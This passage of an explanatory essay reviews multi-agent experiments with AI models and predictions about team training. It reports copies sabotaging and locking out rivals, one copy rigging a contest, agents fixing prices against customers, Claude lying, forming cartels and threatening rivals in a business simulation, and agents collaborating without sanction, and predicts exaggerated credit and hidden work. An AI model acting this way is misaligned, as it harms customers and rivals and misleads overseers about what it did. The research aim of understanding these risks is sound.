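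With 80 copies, Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the code and Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876, but the copies completed few of them. They abandoned changes that conflicted, which happened often. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but largely because each copy kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined frequent work on shared files with a high completion rate. The games were all poor, so Anthropic's measures reflect how well the copies worked together rather than the quality of the games.

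In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and started with no information about the others. The copies soon began to treat interference as deliberate and to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy locking the others out or never reached a settlement.

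Some Mythos 5 copies agreed to hold a contest and keep the programming language that performed best. In one case, the copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The other two accepted the result and gave up their original tasks. The copies solved a bargaining problem by creating their own rule, while one of them used its understanding of the others to get a better deal. This fits the intermediate view well, although the "unfamiliar" partners were all copies of the same model.

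Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did badly both as teammates and as rivals, and newer models did better at both. This is consistent with the two abilities being correlated, but the newer models are also more capable in general. Anthropic nevertheless describes an "orthogonality between prosociality and other capabilities", meaning they are independent. It reasons that Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability also let them use force sooner.

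The evidence supports a weaker claim, that capability doesn't guarantee restraint. It doesn't show that prosociality and capability are independent, because Mythos 5 reached a truce far more often than the two oldest models. But the models' behaviour before a settlement didn't reliably improve, and a measure that counts only truces would miss this.

In a coding run from Anthropic's other experiments, 18 of 30 copies gave a new branch of the code the same name. Such similarity would be ideal in a game where players win by matching, but it is a problem when copies need to divide the work.

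In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product at the same cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in such a market undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. They coordinated easily despite their separate interests, and customers would have paid higher prices as a result, as in Dafoe and colleagues' bid-rigging example.

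Similarity had the opposite effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Agents from different developers might not have defected at the same time or chosen the same price. Neither experiment varied the agents' training, so neither is evidence of transfer.

### Three ways to train a team

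In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes that unsanctioned collaboration between its agents began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. If so, a habit of working together transferred directly to settings where the agents were supposed to work separately.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, predicts that different kinds of team training will cause different problems:

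| Training | How agents earn reward | What agents may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative | They succeed or fail together | To defer to the group, which makes collusion easier, and to send short messages that people find hard to interpret |
| Relative performance | They share a task, but those who seem to contribute more earn more | To free-ride, exaggerate their contribution and hide their work so that others can't take credit for it |
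| Competitive | Each gains by doing well against rivals | To exploit others and seek power over them, and to hold on to their current goal too firmly |

The first prediction combines parts of the pessimistic and intermediate views. An agent that defers to its group may be easy for a selfish member to exploit, as the agents trained on the pair's total were in Trust-and-Split. Such an agent may also help its group do harm. But the agents in Anthropic's pricing game colluded while pursuing their own profits, so collusion doesn't require a shared goal.

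Training on relative performance, unlike training on standard coordination games, gives agents mixed incentives. All the agents gain if the task succeeds, as they would at λ = 1, but each also gains when a teammate appears to have contributed less. An agent could therefore learn both to divide work and to take credit for it in the same training run. Anderson gives the example of automated research in which every agent can see the others' changes, and expects that rewarding the best contributions might teach agents to obscure their own.

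Some evidence on competitive training comes from Claude. After Anthropic trained it on business tasks and on resisting adversarial agents, it lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing businesses. Anderson reports that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Other parts of the training may also have changed between versions, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Still, it suggests that training an agent to resist exploitation can also teach it to exploit others, so adding selfish partners to cooperative training could make agents harder to exploit but also more exploitative.
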